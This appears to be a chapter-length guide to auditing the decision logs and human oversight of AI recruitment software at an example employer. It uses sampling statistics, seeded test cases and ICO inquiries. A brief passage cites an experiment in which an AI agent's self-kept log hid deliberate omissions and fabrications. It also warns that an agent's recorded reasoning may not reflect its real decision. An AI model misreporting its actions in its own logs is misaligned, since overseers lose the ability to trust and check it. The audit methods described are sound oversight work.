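A clean sample doesn't prove that the whole log is clean, but it does limit how bad the log can plausibly be. Suppose a share *p* of all entries is wrong. The chance that one random entry is right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* random entries are all right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The assessor finds the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

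*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 60 clean items, *p* is 4.9%. If 4.9% of the entries were wrong, she would see a clean sample of 60 only one time in 20, so she can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 4.9%. With 300 clean items, the limit falls to about 1%. Dividing three by the sample size gives nearly the same answers.

The assessor checks 60 forms against the log, leaving out the 240 she already knows about, and finds no errors. Up to 4.9% of the remaining 11,760 could still be wrong, which is about 570 people. Checking 300 forms and finding no errors would lower that limit to about 120 people, but would take five times the work. The percentage limit hardly depends on the size of the log unless the log is very small, so a sample of 60 gives about the same limit for 12,000 applications as for 3,000.

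The assessor also checks in the other direction, comparing 60 rejections from the log with Northmere's staff records. Two of them name a reviewer who was on leave that day. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who can tolerate a 5% failure rate may accept a sample of 60 with no failures, but two or more failures may leave too high a risk that the true rate exceeds 5%. Here the estimated failure rate is 3.3%, with a 95% upper limit of about 10%. The reviewer had given a colleague her password before going on holiday. After learning this, the assessor compares the leave calendar with the whole log and finds 290 entries that name a reviewer who was on leave.

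When the document behind an item is missing, the assessor can't replace the item with an easier one. Under the PCAOB standard, she should ordinarily count the item as a failure if she can't examine it in some other way.

Sampling also often misses rare faults. If she had skipped the reconciliation and sampled 60 of the 12,000 forms, she would have had about an 82% chance of missing all 40 failed calls. Even with 300 forms, the chance would have been 36%.

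### Rebuilding past decisions

For the third criterion, the assessor takes 30 rejections and tries to explain each one using only the log. She recalculates the score from the stored ratings and weights, compares it with the pass mark, and checks that the status matches the result.

She succeeds with 21. The other nine date from the first three weeks. In the fourth week a recruiter changed the weight for teamwork, and the software overwrote the old settings. The log shows the same profile name, "Graduate", for applications before and after the change.

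Northmere offers to run the nine CVs through the software again. That would reproduce the result of a knock-out rule if someone had kept the rule, but an AI model may give a different score even when nobody has changed the settings. *Humanless Resources?*, published by the campaign group Privacy International on 9 July 2026, reports a test of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. The group's staff created ten identical listings for a legal officer and sent the same CV to each. Talenteria's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. They also varied when the staff sent the CV ten times to a single listing. Manatal rated one CV, which ChatGPT had written for a technologist post, as both a 55% and a 78% match.

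Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes a further test, in which staff set Talenteria to reject scores from 0 to 6 and send those from 6 to 9 to interview. With those settings, the scores that the same CV received in the first test would have fallen both above and below the threshold. The statuses didn't reliably follow the scores either. Two technologist applications with a score of 2.83 went into the "rejected" folder, while others with the same score did not. Anyone who reconstructed those outcomes from the score and the threshold would have got some wrong, so the log needs to record the action separately.

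The test was small, using free trial accounts and two staff members as candidates. Manatal described its AI features as a beta version. Talenteria (2026) replied that some variability is possible as models, prompts and scoring methods change, and that human reviewers may also weigh the same CV differently. Talenteria had since moved to a newer model and told Privacy International that it releases a new version of its product about once a month. At that pace, Northmere's eight weeks could span two or three versions.

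Talenteria also found it hard to comment conclusively on the individual results without the test data and configuration details. An employer that hasn't stored those details will have the same difficulty when an applicant complains.

Re-running a CV is still useful for measuring how much scores vary. The assessor runs Leila's CV ten times and gets scores from 57 to 66. This suggests that the software's scores vary too much for a strict pass mark of 60, and the board should know that. But the score that counted was the 63 in the log, and no later run can confirm or correct it.

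### Trying to change the log

For this test the assessor submits an application from an invented applicant, to avoid damaging a real person's record, and waits for the log entries to appear. She then asks a reviewer, Northmere's system administrator and a support engineer at the vendor to each try to change the score, change the reason, backdate an entry and delete an entry. She notes who succeeds and whether each attempt is logged.

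The reviewer can't change anything. The administrator can replace the reason, after which the log displays only the new one. He can also remove every entry about an applicant with a "delete applicant" button, which the vendor added for privacy requests. This would be the easiest way for someone at Northmere to hide an embarrassing rejection. The vendor could fix this by making each deletion leave a stub with the time, the account used and the reason for the deletion, but no personal data.

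Some vendors sell "tamper-evident" logs. In a typical design, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so a change to an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the vendor also deposits a recent hash with an independent party. An assessor can check the log by recomputing the chain and comparing the result with the deposited hash.

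This protects the entries that are in the log. As *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out, an event that never entered the log breaks no link, so the chain still verifies. It cites an experiment in which an AI agent's software kept a log of itself. The hash chain flagged none of 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The experiment was small, but the reasoning applies to any log. No test for tampering would have caught Northmere's 40 failed calls.

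### Retention and access

The assessor asks, without warning, for an entry from the first day of the campaign, and Northmere produces it in an hour. Northmere's policy is to keep entries for a year, which is longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum, but the vendor's software deletes them after 90 days by default. The oldest entries are 81 days old, so the software will start deleting them next week. She tells Northmere that afternoon, before finishing any other test, because losing those entries would limit what she can conclude.

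To check access, she compares the accounts that can open the log with the current staff list. Of the 19 accounts, four belong to people who have left, and one is a test account that the vendor made when it installed the system. She then signs in as an ordinary reviewer and tries to open a record that the reviewer shouldn't see by changing the applicant number in a request to the server, but the server rejects the request.

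### Turning the results into a conclusion

Northmere meets none of the five criteria in full. Under the framework of Lam and colleagues, the published report would have to give the result on each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. They note that AI auditing has no widely accepted set of outcomes like the four types of opinion in financial auditing. A bare "fail" would be accurate but would hide that much of the log is usable. The times are reliable once corrected for the time zone, and the sample turned up no wrong scores. The reasons and some of the reviewers' names are unreliable.

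The report should also separate design failures, such as treating a blank score as a rejection, from operating failures, such as sharing a password.

Northmere's managers may offer a signed statement that the log is complete. The IAASB treats such statements as necessary evidence but never sufficient on their own. Its standard also limits the conclusion to the period under review, so a clean result for these eight weeks would not have covered the ninth week.

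### When an AI agent takes the steps

Suppose Northmere replaces the scoring software with an AI agent, a program that chooses its own steps and uses other software to carry them out. For Leila's application, the agent might read her CV, look up her degree course on the web, request a skills-test result from another company, write a summary, update the applicant database and schedule the rejection email. Her rejection would then leave records in six systems.

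*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, its tool calls and their parameters, the outputs and the outcomes. It also recommends recording the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how any information it retrieved influenced it. Where several agents work together, it makes whoever operates the software that coordinates them responsible for keeping their records coherent. At Northmere that could be the employer, the vendor or a third company, and the assessor should find out which before she asks for the log.

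Her tests stay the same in principle but take more work. To trace an application, she needs one identifier that every tool records, or she'll have to match events by time across six clocks. To reconcile the counts, she compares the agent's log with each tool's own records. If the database contains 9,000 status changes and the agent's log contains 8,950, she has 50 changes to explain. To rebuild a decision, she needs a copy of the web page as the agent read it, because the university may have edited the page since. The recorded reasoning can suggest where to look, but a model generated it, and it may not match what determined the rejection.

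Showing that an agent broke a rule is also easier than showing that it never did. Say Northmere allows the agent to reject only people who fail a knock-out question. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* explains that one authenticated action and a complete record of the agent's permissions can be enough to prove a breach. To support a claim of no breaches, the assessor needs independent records that would have captured any breach. Northmere could get them by routing every status change through a gateway that the agent can't bypass and that keeps its own log.

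### When the vendor holds the log

The vendor stores Northmere's scoring log on its own servers. The assessor watches the vendor export the log and records the query, the date range and the number of rows, so she can tell whether anyone filtered entries out.

The IAASB treats evidence from outside an organisation as generally more reliable, unless the source isn't knowledgeable or objective. The vendor knows its system well but has a commercial interest in a good result, so its log shouldn't be considered more reliable just because it comes from outside. The invoice was a useful check because the vendor's accounts department had no reason to make it agree with the log, as were the records on Northmere's web and mail servers, which the vendor couldn't edit.

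A vendor may refuse access altogether, perhaps to protect other customers' data. The assessor can then try other methods, such as submitting applications from invented applicants and asking for their records. If those don't give her enough evidence, the IAASB standard requires her to qualify her conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. An employer can avoid this by negotiating a right to a full export and to access for an assessor before it signs the contract, when it will have more bargaining power than during a dispute.

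### The log as a privacy risk

A good log contains names, CVs, scores, reasons for rejection and dates, often for thousands of people the company never hired. Critics can fairly object that keeping more of this data means a breach could expose more of it. The exposure of McHire in 2025 is a strong example.

According to ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, 90% of McDonald's franchisees use the recruitment platform McHire, where applicants chat with a bot made by Paradox.ai. In June 2025 two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, tried "123456" as both the username and the password on a login page for Paradox staff and got in as administrators of a test restaurant. They applied for a job there and saw that their application's number was about 64 million. When they lowered the number by one in a request to the server, they got another applicant's details.

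The server returned names, email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses. It also returned every change in an applicant's status and every form they had submitted, which is much of what an activity log contains. Carroll and Curry reported the problem on 30 June, and the password stopped working within two hours.

Accounts of the incident's size are mostly compatible, but some count the data an intruder could have reached and others count what the researchers downloaded. Carroll and Curry wrote that the flaws gave access to the data of more than 64 million applicants, and Krebs on Security (2025) likewise reported 64 million exposed records. In its *Responsible Security Update* (2025), Paradox said that the researchers had downloaded only seven chat records, five of them with personal details, and that most of the chat records weren't tied to a candidate. McDonald's also stressed the five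 records, according to Communications of the ACM.

Paradox was also confident, "based on our records", that no other outsider had used the test account. It could say this only because it kept a log of access. But the claim covers just that account, and Carroll and Curry wrote that anyone with a McHire account and access to any inbox could have reached the same data. To rule out other intruders, Paradox would have needed to check every request for an applicant's record, from every account.

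The access tests at Northmere look for both kinds of flaw. Nobody had logged in to the test account since 2019, so a comparison with the current staff list should have caught it. Changing the applicant number takes a few minutes, although Paradox said its penetration tests had missed the problem.

An employer can also reduce the damage a leak would do by keeping CVs out of the log. Instead of copying the CV into every entry, Northmere could store it once, under tighter access, and log only its hash and an applicant number. Someone who stole the log alone would get scores and times without names.

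The objection still partly holds, because somebody has to keep the CVs. If Northmere deletes Leila's CV, the hash can prove whether a copy she sends in is the file the software scored. But if she has lost her copy too, nobody can check whether 63 was a fair score. Northmere therefore has to keep and protect the CVs for as long as applicants can realistically challenge a decision.

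## A worked review of human oversight at the same employer

Northmere's three reviewers confirmed nearly every rejection that the system proposed. With the log corrected for the time zone and the shared password, the assessor knows roughly who confirmed what, and when. To find out whether this checking protected any applicants, she asks four questions:

1. Can a reviewer change the result?
2. Do reviewers have enough time?
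3. Do they look at the applications?
4. Do they catch the system's mistakes?

She takes them in this order because a reviewer who can't restore a rejected applicant can't correct a mistake, however carefully they read.

The questions overlap with four conditions for effective oversight that the EDPS borrows from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The overseer needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, the freedom to act on that judgement, and "fitting intentions", which means wanting to reduce the risks to the people affected. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites much the same conditions as both necessary and sufficient. A free, informed and well-meaning reviewer can still miss things, though, so the assessor also measures results. She can't test intentions directly, but she can look for pressures that might distort them, such as targets or an irritated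 manager.

### Can a reviewer change the result?

Northmere gives the assessor a test copy of the system, with the same settings and permissions as the live one but a dummy mail server. She invents an applicant, lets the system reject him, and asks each reviewer to send him to interview.

| Check | What the assessor does | What happens at Northmere |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Has each reviewer try from their own account | Two succeed; the third, who joined in week five, can only confirm rejections |
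| Status | Looks the applicant up in the database | "Rejected" changes to "interview" within a minute |
| Email | Looks in the mail queue | The rejection email is still there and goes out on schedule |
| Log | Reads the new entry | It has the name, time, and old and new status, but no reason, because that field is optional |

The email fault would send a restored applicant both an invitation and a rejection. The assessor checks the live mail server to see whether this happened to any of the 27 people whom reviewers restored during the eight weeks. Eleven of them received a rejection email, and four of those never appeared at the next stage. She tells Northmere immediately, so that someone can ring them.

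She also tests whether a reviewer can stop the whole system. The EDPS checklist recommends giving operators "stop-the-line" authority that they can use without risk of reprisal when they suspect a systemic fault. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual paper on software security, suggests measuring how long a halt takes in a drill and comparing it with the time before harm occurs. In the drill at Northmere, the assessor tells a reviewer that a knock-out rule is rejecting people wrongly. The reviewer has no control for stopping the rule and emails the administrator, who switches it off three hours later. Rejection emails wait two days before they are sent, so the administrator still has time to hold the ones already in the queue, but he doesn't think to do so.

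### What disagreeing costs a reviewer

The test copy can show only what the software permits. In March 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, published a consultation draft called *Meaningful Human Intervention*, which distinguishes formal authority from the freedom to use it. In one of its examples, a manager receives an alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the system has picked the wrong person, but nobody has told the manager how to correct the system. The AP issued its final guidance that July, and Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) lists online job applications among the decisions it covers.

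Fear of scrutiny can stop people from overriding a system, just as a missing override button can. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it but rarely did. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. According to the AP, a handbook for advisers stated that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it".

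This example complicates the case for activity logs, because the log contributed to the problem. Northmere should record confirmations in the same detail as overrides and ask reviewers to give reasons for both. If reviewers have to explain only their disagreements, agreeing will always be easier.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* offers a useful test of authority, which is that overriding must not harm a reviewer's career where managers measure staff on throughput. The assessor therefore reads the reviewers' appraisal forms, where the only number is applications processed per hour. She also sorts the 27 overrides by reviewer and week. One reviewer made 19 of them, all in the first three weeks. In a private interview, this reviewer says that nobody told her to stop, but that the head of recruitment asked her to justify her choices in front of the team after a hiring manager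 complained about a candidate.

The assessor finds the email that called the meeting, but she can't prove the meeting caused the change. A recruiter also changed the weight for teamwork in week four, which may have improved the scores. She reports the timing and both possible causes. There are only three reviewers, so the head of recruitment could easily guess which of them had spoken to the assessor. She therefore leaves the interview out of the report and relies on the email and the counts.

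The AP argues that reviewers should be free to go against the algorithm without being punished for mistakes, but that the employer can still assess how well they intervene.

### Do reviewers have enough time?

This question needs little more than a staff rota and some arithmetic:

- Time needed: 9,000 rejections × 3 minutes = 450 hours
- Time available: 3 reviewers × 6 hours a week × 8 weeks = 144 hours
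- Applications they could read: 144 hours ÷ 3 minutes = 2,880

The available time comes to 58 seconds for each of the 9,000 rejections. Leaving out the 240 applications that never reached the reviewers' queue reduces the review time needed only to 438 hours. The calculation favors Northmere, because it assumes that the reviewers spend no time on the 3,000 people who advanced.

The AP says there is no ideal amount of time for a review and suggests going through the process with reviewers several times to see how long they take, with synthetic data if necessary. The assessor gives each reviewer 20 invented applications and no deadline. The median time is just over three minutes, which supports the three-minute figure if Northmere objects that it is too long. Some rejections are quicker, such as when an applicant lacks a required qualification. But even if half of the rejections took only 30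 seconds, the reviewers would have about 85 seconds for each of the others.

Averages also hide the busiest days. The three reviewers have a combined 7.2 hours in the two days between a rejection and its email, which is enough to review 144 applications, but Leila's post alone produced 360 rejections in one morning.

To read everything, Northmere would need ten reviewers working the present hours, or nearly 19 hours a week from each of the three it has. It could instead decide openly to read less. Where reviewers have less time than a competent person needs, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends letting the system act on its own within set limits while people audit a sample. The paper predicts that at high volumes such audits would catch more errors than individual approvals, though it hasn't tested this. Its advice is also meant for software actions that somebody can undo.

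The EDPS is more cautious about sampling, since it usually happens after the decision has taken effect and doesn't help people outside the sample. Northmere could avoid the delay by drawing its sample before the emails go out. It could also read more of the applications just below the pass mark, where a small error in the score is most likely to change the result. But at least 6,120 people would still be rejected without anyone reading their applications, and Northmere would have to treat those rejections as automated decisions and meet the legal conditions for them.

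### Do reviewers look at the applications?

As evidence of reviewers' attention, the log records which applications they opened, for how long, and in what order. Before relying on any of it, the assessor opens 20 applications in the test copy, times each one with a stopwatch, and compares her notes with the log. She finds that hovering over a name shows the first lines of a CV without creating a log entry.

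**Openings.** The log records an opening for 2,628 (30%) of the 8,760 rejections that followed scoring. Reviewers may have glanced at a preview of some of the others. Some products also load the next application in advance and log that as an opening, which can inflate the count. The assessor matches each bulk rejection to the openings before it, because a reviewer who reads 30 applications and then rejects them all with one click has still reviewed each one.

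The reviewers kept those 2,628 applications open for 40 seconds on average, or about 29 hours in total. They spent roughly 100 hours on the 3,000 people who advanced, or about two minutes each. Short times are stronger evidence than long ones, because nobody can read a two-page CV in four seconds, but an application left open over lunch can look like 50 minutes of review.

**Order.** Reviewers began at the top of each list, and the logs show hardly any openings for candidates in the bottom half. They also saw the system's score first, because the dashboard displays it beside the candidate's name. The AP warns that people anchor on whatever they see first. Alphabetical order can also skew reviews, and the AP gives the example of a list sorted by place, which could lead to more investigations of people from Amsterdam than from Zoetermeer. Northmere could shuffle each list and hide the score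 until the reviewer has recorded a judgment.

The reviewers spent most of their time on applicants the system already favoured, who were the least likely to be wrongly rejected.

### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

To measure this, the assessor uses seeded cases, a method the AP calls "mystery shopping". The employer deliberately introduces misleading data or outputs and checks whether the reviewer disagrees.

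She writes 60 strong applications and asks two hiring managers from outside the recruitment team to judge them against Northmere's criteria, without seeing any scores. She keeps 40 that both managers would interview and gives each a score well below the pass mark. These are her seeded cases. She adds 40 weak applications with correctly low scores, because a reviewer who passed everybody would otherwise get full marks. She then mixes in 280 anonymised copies of ordinary applications.

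That makes 360 applications, or 120 for each reviewer. At three minutes each, the applications fill exactly one week of the reviewers' scheduled hours. The assessor tells the reviewers that this is a test but doesn't tell them how many scores are wrong.

The reviewers catch 22 of the 40 seeded cases, or 55%, and rescue none of the weak applicants. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) runs from about 40% to 69%. Four times as many cases would roughly halve its width. If the reviewers had caught 88 of 160, the interval would be about 47% to 63%.

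The result varies by type of mistake:

| Why the score was too low | Cases caught |
|---|---|
| The software lost half of a two-column CV | 9 of 10 |
| It didn't recognise a foreign degree | 7 of 10 |
| It ignored experience from another industry | 4 of 10 |
| It marked the applicant down for a career break | 2 of 10 |

With only ten cases per type, the intervals are wide. The interval for career breaks runs from 6% to 51%, and the one for two-column CVs from 60% to 98%. These don't overlap, so the difference between the two types is probably real, but the assessor can't say much about the two types with results in between.

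Like the system, the reviewers probably counted career breaks against applicants, so they saw nothing to correct. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes the same problem in software security, where a checker may be independent of the builder on one kind of fault but miss the same faults as the builder on another. The paper recommends reporting results for each kind separately. Northmere could also use the missed cases to train reviewers. The EDPS cites research in which direct exposure to system failures during training reduced automation bias.

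### Using seeded cases safely

Because the test ran in a copy, no real applicant received a false score or lost an interview place to an invented applicant. But the reviewers had three minutes for each application and knew someone was watching, neither of which is true of their normal work, so the 55% is probably near the upper limit of what they achieve. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a similar problem with research on oversight, which it finds is either largely conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks.

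Placing seeded cases in the live queue would be more realistic. Airports already do something like this with Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS describes as a way to keep operators alert. The software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, then immediately tells the screener whether they spotted the item. For live use in recruitment, the assessor would set these rules:

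- Invent the whole applicant, and never change a real person's score.
- Withdraw the applicant as soon as the reviewer decides, before any invitation goes out or any list closes.
- Keep the case out of the vendor's training data and Northmere's recruitment statistics.
- Use a few cases a week. Forty would take two hours to read, which is time for 40 real applications.
- Replace the cases regularly, so that reviewers don't learn to recognise them.

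Whether to tell the reviewers about the tests is a harder decision. Secret tests give the most natural results until someone discovers them, and then reviewers may distrust management and suspect every unusual CV. The AP warns that monitoring reviewers can make them less willing to question the algorithm openly, and says that how an employer communicates about monitoring can help prevent this. Northmere's best option is probably to tell reviewers that tests happen throughout the year but not when, give each reviewer their own results privately, and keep those results out of appraisals. Some reviewers may then read more carefully all year, so the tests would partly change the behaviour they measure, but applicants would benefit.

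### What the override rate can and can't tell

Many employers will want a simpler measure, and the override rate is the obvious one because any decent log contains it. The assessor counts as overrides only cases in which a reviewer moved forward someone whom the score or rank would have excluded. Northmere also rejected 1,310 people who scored at or above the pass mark, but rejections like Leila's came from selecting everyone below a certain rank. Software that compares each outcome with the pass mark would record all 1,310 as overrides. That would be 11% of the scored applications and would make the reviewers look very independent.

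There were 27 of these among about 8,800 proposed rejections, which is 0.3%. To interpret that figure, let *e* be the share of proposed rejections that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct ones that they mistakenly overturn. Then:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

If reviewers never overturn a correct output, *f* is zero and the override rate is *e* × *c*. The assessor has the two outside hiring managers read the 27 applications. They agree with every override, so this simplification is reasonable here.

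In the vendor's tests, 5% of the system's proposed rejections were wrong. If reviewers caught 55% of those, as they did in the seeded cases, they would override 0.05 × 0.55, or 2.75%, of all proposed rejections. At that rate, Northmere's reviewers would have overridden about 240 rejections, but they overrode 27.

Either factor could explain the gap. If reviewers caught 55% of mistakes, the system's error rate must be about 0.55%, which means it made 49 mistakes and reviewers missed 22. If the system erred in 5% of cases, it made about 440 mistakes, and reviewers caught 6% of them and missed more than 400. Combinations in between also fit, such as a 2% error rate and a 15% catch rate.

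The records of which applications reviewers opened make it more likely that checking was poor. If reviewers caught 55% of the mistakes in the 30% of applications they opened, and none in the rest, they would catch 16.5% of all mistakes in live use. At 40 seconds per application, the rate would probably be even lower. This estimate is rough, because mistakes may cluster just below the pass mark, where reviewers look most.

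The same equation helps interpret published figures. The EDPS mentions an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. The 5% override rate might mean that the officers corrected every mistake of a system that errs in 5% of cases, or half the mistakes of one that errs in 10%. They might also have overridden correct recommendations.

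*Builder, Defender, Breaker* states that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero isn't reviewing. That conclusion requires enough cases. If the machine errs in 5% of cases and a conscientious reviewer catches 55% of those errors, the reviewer would still have about a 6% chance of finding nothing to override in 100 cases. After 300 cases without an override, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

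### A blind second reading

To find out which explanation is right, the assessor draws a random sample of 300 from the 8,760 rejections that followed scoring. She mixes in 100 applications that advanced, so that readers can't assume every applicant was rejected, and removes the scores, ranks and outcomes. Two trained readers from outside the team then decide separately whether each applicant should have advanced. The EDPS calls this a parallel "four-eyes" check, in which neither person knows the other's decision. A third reader settles any disagreements.

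If the system rarely errs and the reviewers missed only 22 people, a sample of 300 rejections should contain about one wrongful rejection or none, compared with about 14 if the reviewers missed more than 400. At three minutes per application, the two readers need 40 hours in total to check which explanation fits.

They find 12 wrongful rejections, or 4% of the sample, with a 95% interval of about 2.3% to 6.9%. Across all 8,760 rejections, that suggests Northmere wrongly rejected about 350 people, with a plausible range of 200 to 600. Adding the 27 people whom reviewers rescued gives about 377 mistakes by the system, an error rate of 4.3%, so the vendor's figure was roughly right. The reviewers' live catch rate is 27 out of 377, or about 7%, with a range of roughly 4% to 12%.

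These figures depend on the readers' judgement. If the readers wrongly favoured even 1% of the people Northmere was right to reject, about three of the 12 would be false alarms. The assessor can check for this by slipping some of her weak invented applications into the pile. She should also report how often the two readers disagreed, because frequent disagreement would mean the criteria are too vague to test anyone against.

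Northmere should now reconsider 12 identifiable applicants. Roughly 340 others who also need reconsidering are among the rejections the readers didn't see, and it makes sense to start looking for them just below the pass mark.

A version that takes less work can run all year. For a small random share of applications, reviewers record their own decision before the system reveals its score. The AP suggests comparing such decisions with the algorithm's output, which it calls "cognitive forcing". It also suggests giving reviewers some cases with no algorithmic output at all. Either method lets the employer continually estimate how often a careful reader would disagree with the system.

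### When the override rate becomes a target

After seeing the expected override rate of 2.75%, the head of recruitment proposes making it a target. A reviewer could meet that target without reading any applications, by overriding 240 of the proposed rejections at random. About ten of those rejections would have been mistakes, and the other 230 applicants would take places at the next stage from stronger ones. The override rate would match the target, but the catch rate would fall below 3%.

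The EDPS checklist recommends tracking both error detection and override frequency and reporting them to management. The AP rightly treats override frequency only as a starting point for further investigation. If a reviewer goes from 19 overrides in three weeks to none in five weeks, someone should talk to her, but the drop alone isn't enough to tell whether she was right before or after it.

Speed targets also weaken human oversight. Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and issued debt notices. Staff were responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. Northmere's appraisal form creates a milder version of the same incentive by including applications per hour.

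If Northmere wants a target, it could use both the catch rate on seeded cases and the share of weak applicants whom reviewers rescue. It needs the second figure because reviewers could achieve a perfect catch rate by rescuing everyone. It should not aim for a rising number of overrides, since the EDPS considers a system that needs frequent correction unfit for use until someone repairs it.

### Is human oversight worth relying on?

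Northmere's results are consistent with *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), which surveys 41 such policies and argues that people are unable to perform the oversight the policies require. Overrides can make decisions worse as well as better. The policies still give a false sense of security, and they let agencies and vendors evade responsibility while front-line staff take the blame. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their proposed oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to review and approve those justifications before an agency adopts the system.

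Some organisations and experts who responded to the AP's consultation similarly warned that involving a reviewer can legitimise a system while making it less accountable, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*.

Other writers accept much of Green's evidence but draw more hopeful conclusions from it. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* notes that oversight sometimes works, as when child welfare experts corrected erroneous algorithmic advice, but argues that the law should require tests because oversight often fails. Walter (2023) would use human monitors only where someone has proved that they prevent harm in the case at hand. The EDPS also presents a proposal by Laux (2023) to design oversight around distrust of the overseers by rotating them, having several people decide together, and publishing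 the results of tests on their performance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as one layer in a larger system of risk management and defines it as effective when it reduces the frequency and severity of harm.

Green and his critics therefore largely agree on the evidence. They differ more on whether organisations can make oversight good enough at a reasonable cost, and Northmere's numbers give some support to both sides. Reviewers who caught 7% of mistakes in live work caught 55% when they had time to read, so better conditions probably help a great deal. But about 170 of the 377 mistakes would still get through, and Northmere would have to pay for roughly 450 hours of reading. If the vendor halved the system's errors and the reviewers stayed as they are, about 175 would get through. Northmere should get prices for both options before it hires seven more reviewers.

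Green wrote about governments, and a supermarket has no democratic process through which the public could approve its recruitment software. But his demand for evidence in advance is easy to apply to a company. The seeded test took 18 hours of reviewers' time, plus the work of preparing the cases. Northmere could have run it before buying the system. The board would then have known that reviewers tend to miss mistakes involving career breaks before it relied on them to catch those mistakes.

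### Wording the findings

A finding should give the test, the period and the number, and state whether the design or the operation failed. It should also distinguish "this didn't happen" from "the employer can't show that it happened". The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, reports that the AP was concerned about both possibilities: that meaningful human intervention did not always follow when software selected a case, or that the tax authority had not yet been able to demonstrate it. At Northmere, the preview leaves no trace, so the assessor can write that 70% of the rejected applications have no record of anyone looking at them, but not that nobody did.

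| Question | Too vague to use | Finding for Northmere |
|---|---|---|
| Can a reviewer change the result? | "Reviewers have override capability." | Design not effective. In a test copy, two of three reviewers could reverse a rejection, but the rejection email still went out. In live use, 11 of the 27 people whom reviewers restored received one. |
| Do reviewers have enough time? | "Resources are stretched at peak periods." | Design not effective. Northmere scheduled 144 hours for work that takes about 450 at three minutes per application. At that pace, reviewers could read at most 2,880 of 9,000 rejected applications. |
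| Do they look at the applications? | "Reviewers consider each application." | Operation not effective. For 6,132 of 8,760 scored rejections (70%), Northmere has no record that anyone opened the full application first. For the other 30%, the log can't establish how carefully anyone read. |
| Do they catch mistakes? | "Human review provides an additional safeguard." | Operation not effective. In an announced test with enough time to read, reviewers caught 22 of 40 seeded mistakes (55%; 95% interval 40% to 69%). In live work over the eight weeks, they caught an estimated 7% (about 4% to 12%), based on a blind second reading of 300 rejections. |

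## The UK regulator's inquiries into vendors and employers

The ICO has inquired into automated hiring twice. From August 2023 to May 2024 it audited vendors, whose tools were designed only to support recruiters' decisions. From March 2025 to January 2026 it asked 37 employers how they used such tools, and concluded that the software was probably making the decisions at 16 of them.

### The vendor audits

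The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) covers audits of vendors that agreed to take part. Their tools found candidates, screened applications, or assessed people through games, tests or interviews. The auditors read policies, interviewed privacy and technical staff, and examined documents such as system specifications. In describing its method, the ICO doesn't mention putting test applications through the tools. The audits also left out generative AI, so they are weak evidence about the language models that some vendors now use to read CVs.

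The ICO made 296 recommendations. The ICO says in its summary that vendors accepted all of them, but its detailed figures are 97% accepted and 3% (about nine) partly accepted. It later followed up with vendors that had serious outstanding problems and confirmed that they had started work on those problems. Many recommendations were about general privacy issues, such as some vendors guessing applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names.

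The findings on human review are mostly about vendors' own staff checking samples of the software's output, rather than recruiters deciding on applicants. Most vendors did these checks. Staff were trained in what to look for and how to record problems if the check was a formal stage, but if it was informal they were usually untrained and checked inconsistently. One vendor, which ran a search tool over a large database of profiles, didn't check the results. It relied on recruiters to report bad suggestions, but it hadn't told them this and gave them no way to do it.

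Other vendors did better by checking a random sample of grades, reviewing grades that recruiters had changed, and tracking how many were changed. The random sample is the most valuable of these checks because recruiters won't correct a wrongly low grade on an application they never open.

Vendors usually tested accuracy before launch, against minimum targets they set themselves. One vendor had done no planned testing and relied on its tool being "at least better than random". That is a low standard. If 100 of 400 applicants deserve an interview, choosing 40 at random would include about 10 of them, so a tool that found 11 would be better than random.

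The ICO noted that this tool gave only indicative grades in very limited areas, that hiring managers were told this in training materials, and that recruiters corrected inaccurate grades. It added that "better than random" accuracy would usually not satisfy the law if the software made decisions without a person. The accuracy a tool needs therefore depends on how recruiters use it, which the vendor audits didn't cover.

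The ICO found that some vendors automatically logged who had read, edited or deleted personal information but never meaningfully reviewed the logs. It told vendors to keep records of their human reviews, including the reasons and any changes made, and to write down when a person may override the algorithm. Vendors' risk assessments often didn't make clear who had checked that the safeguards they described worked. One vendor hadn't reviewed its assessments since 2019, despite several significant changes to its product.

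### What the ICO found at employers

The second inquiry led to *Recruitment rewired*, which the ICO published on 31 March 2026. According to its *Introduction*, ICO staff looked for employers by searching the web and the customer case studies on more than ten vendors' websites, then read privacy notices and careers pages for signs of automated decisions. They picked employers across a range of sectors, vendors and recruitment stages. Sixteen employers met the ICO by video and 21 corresponded by email, so all 37 seem to have replied in some form.

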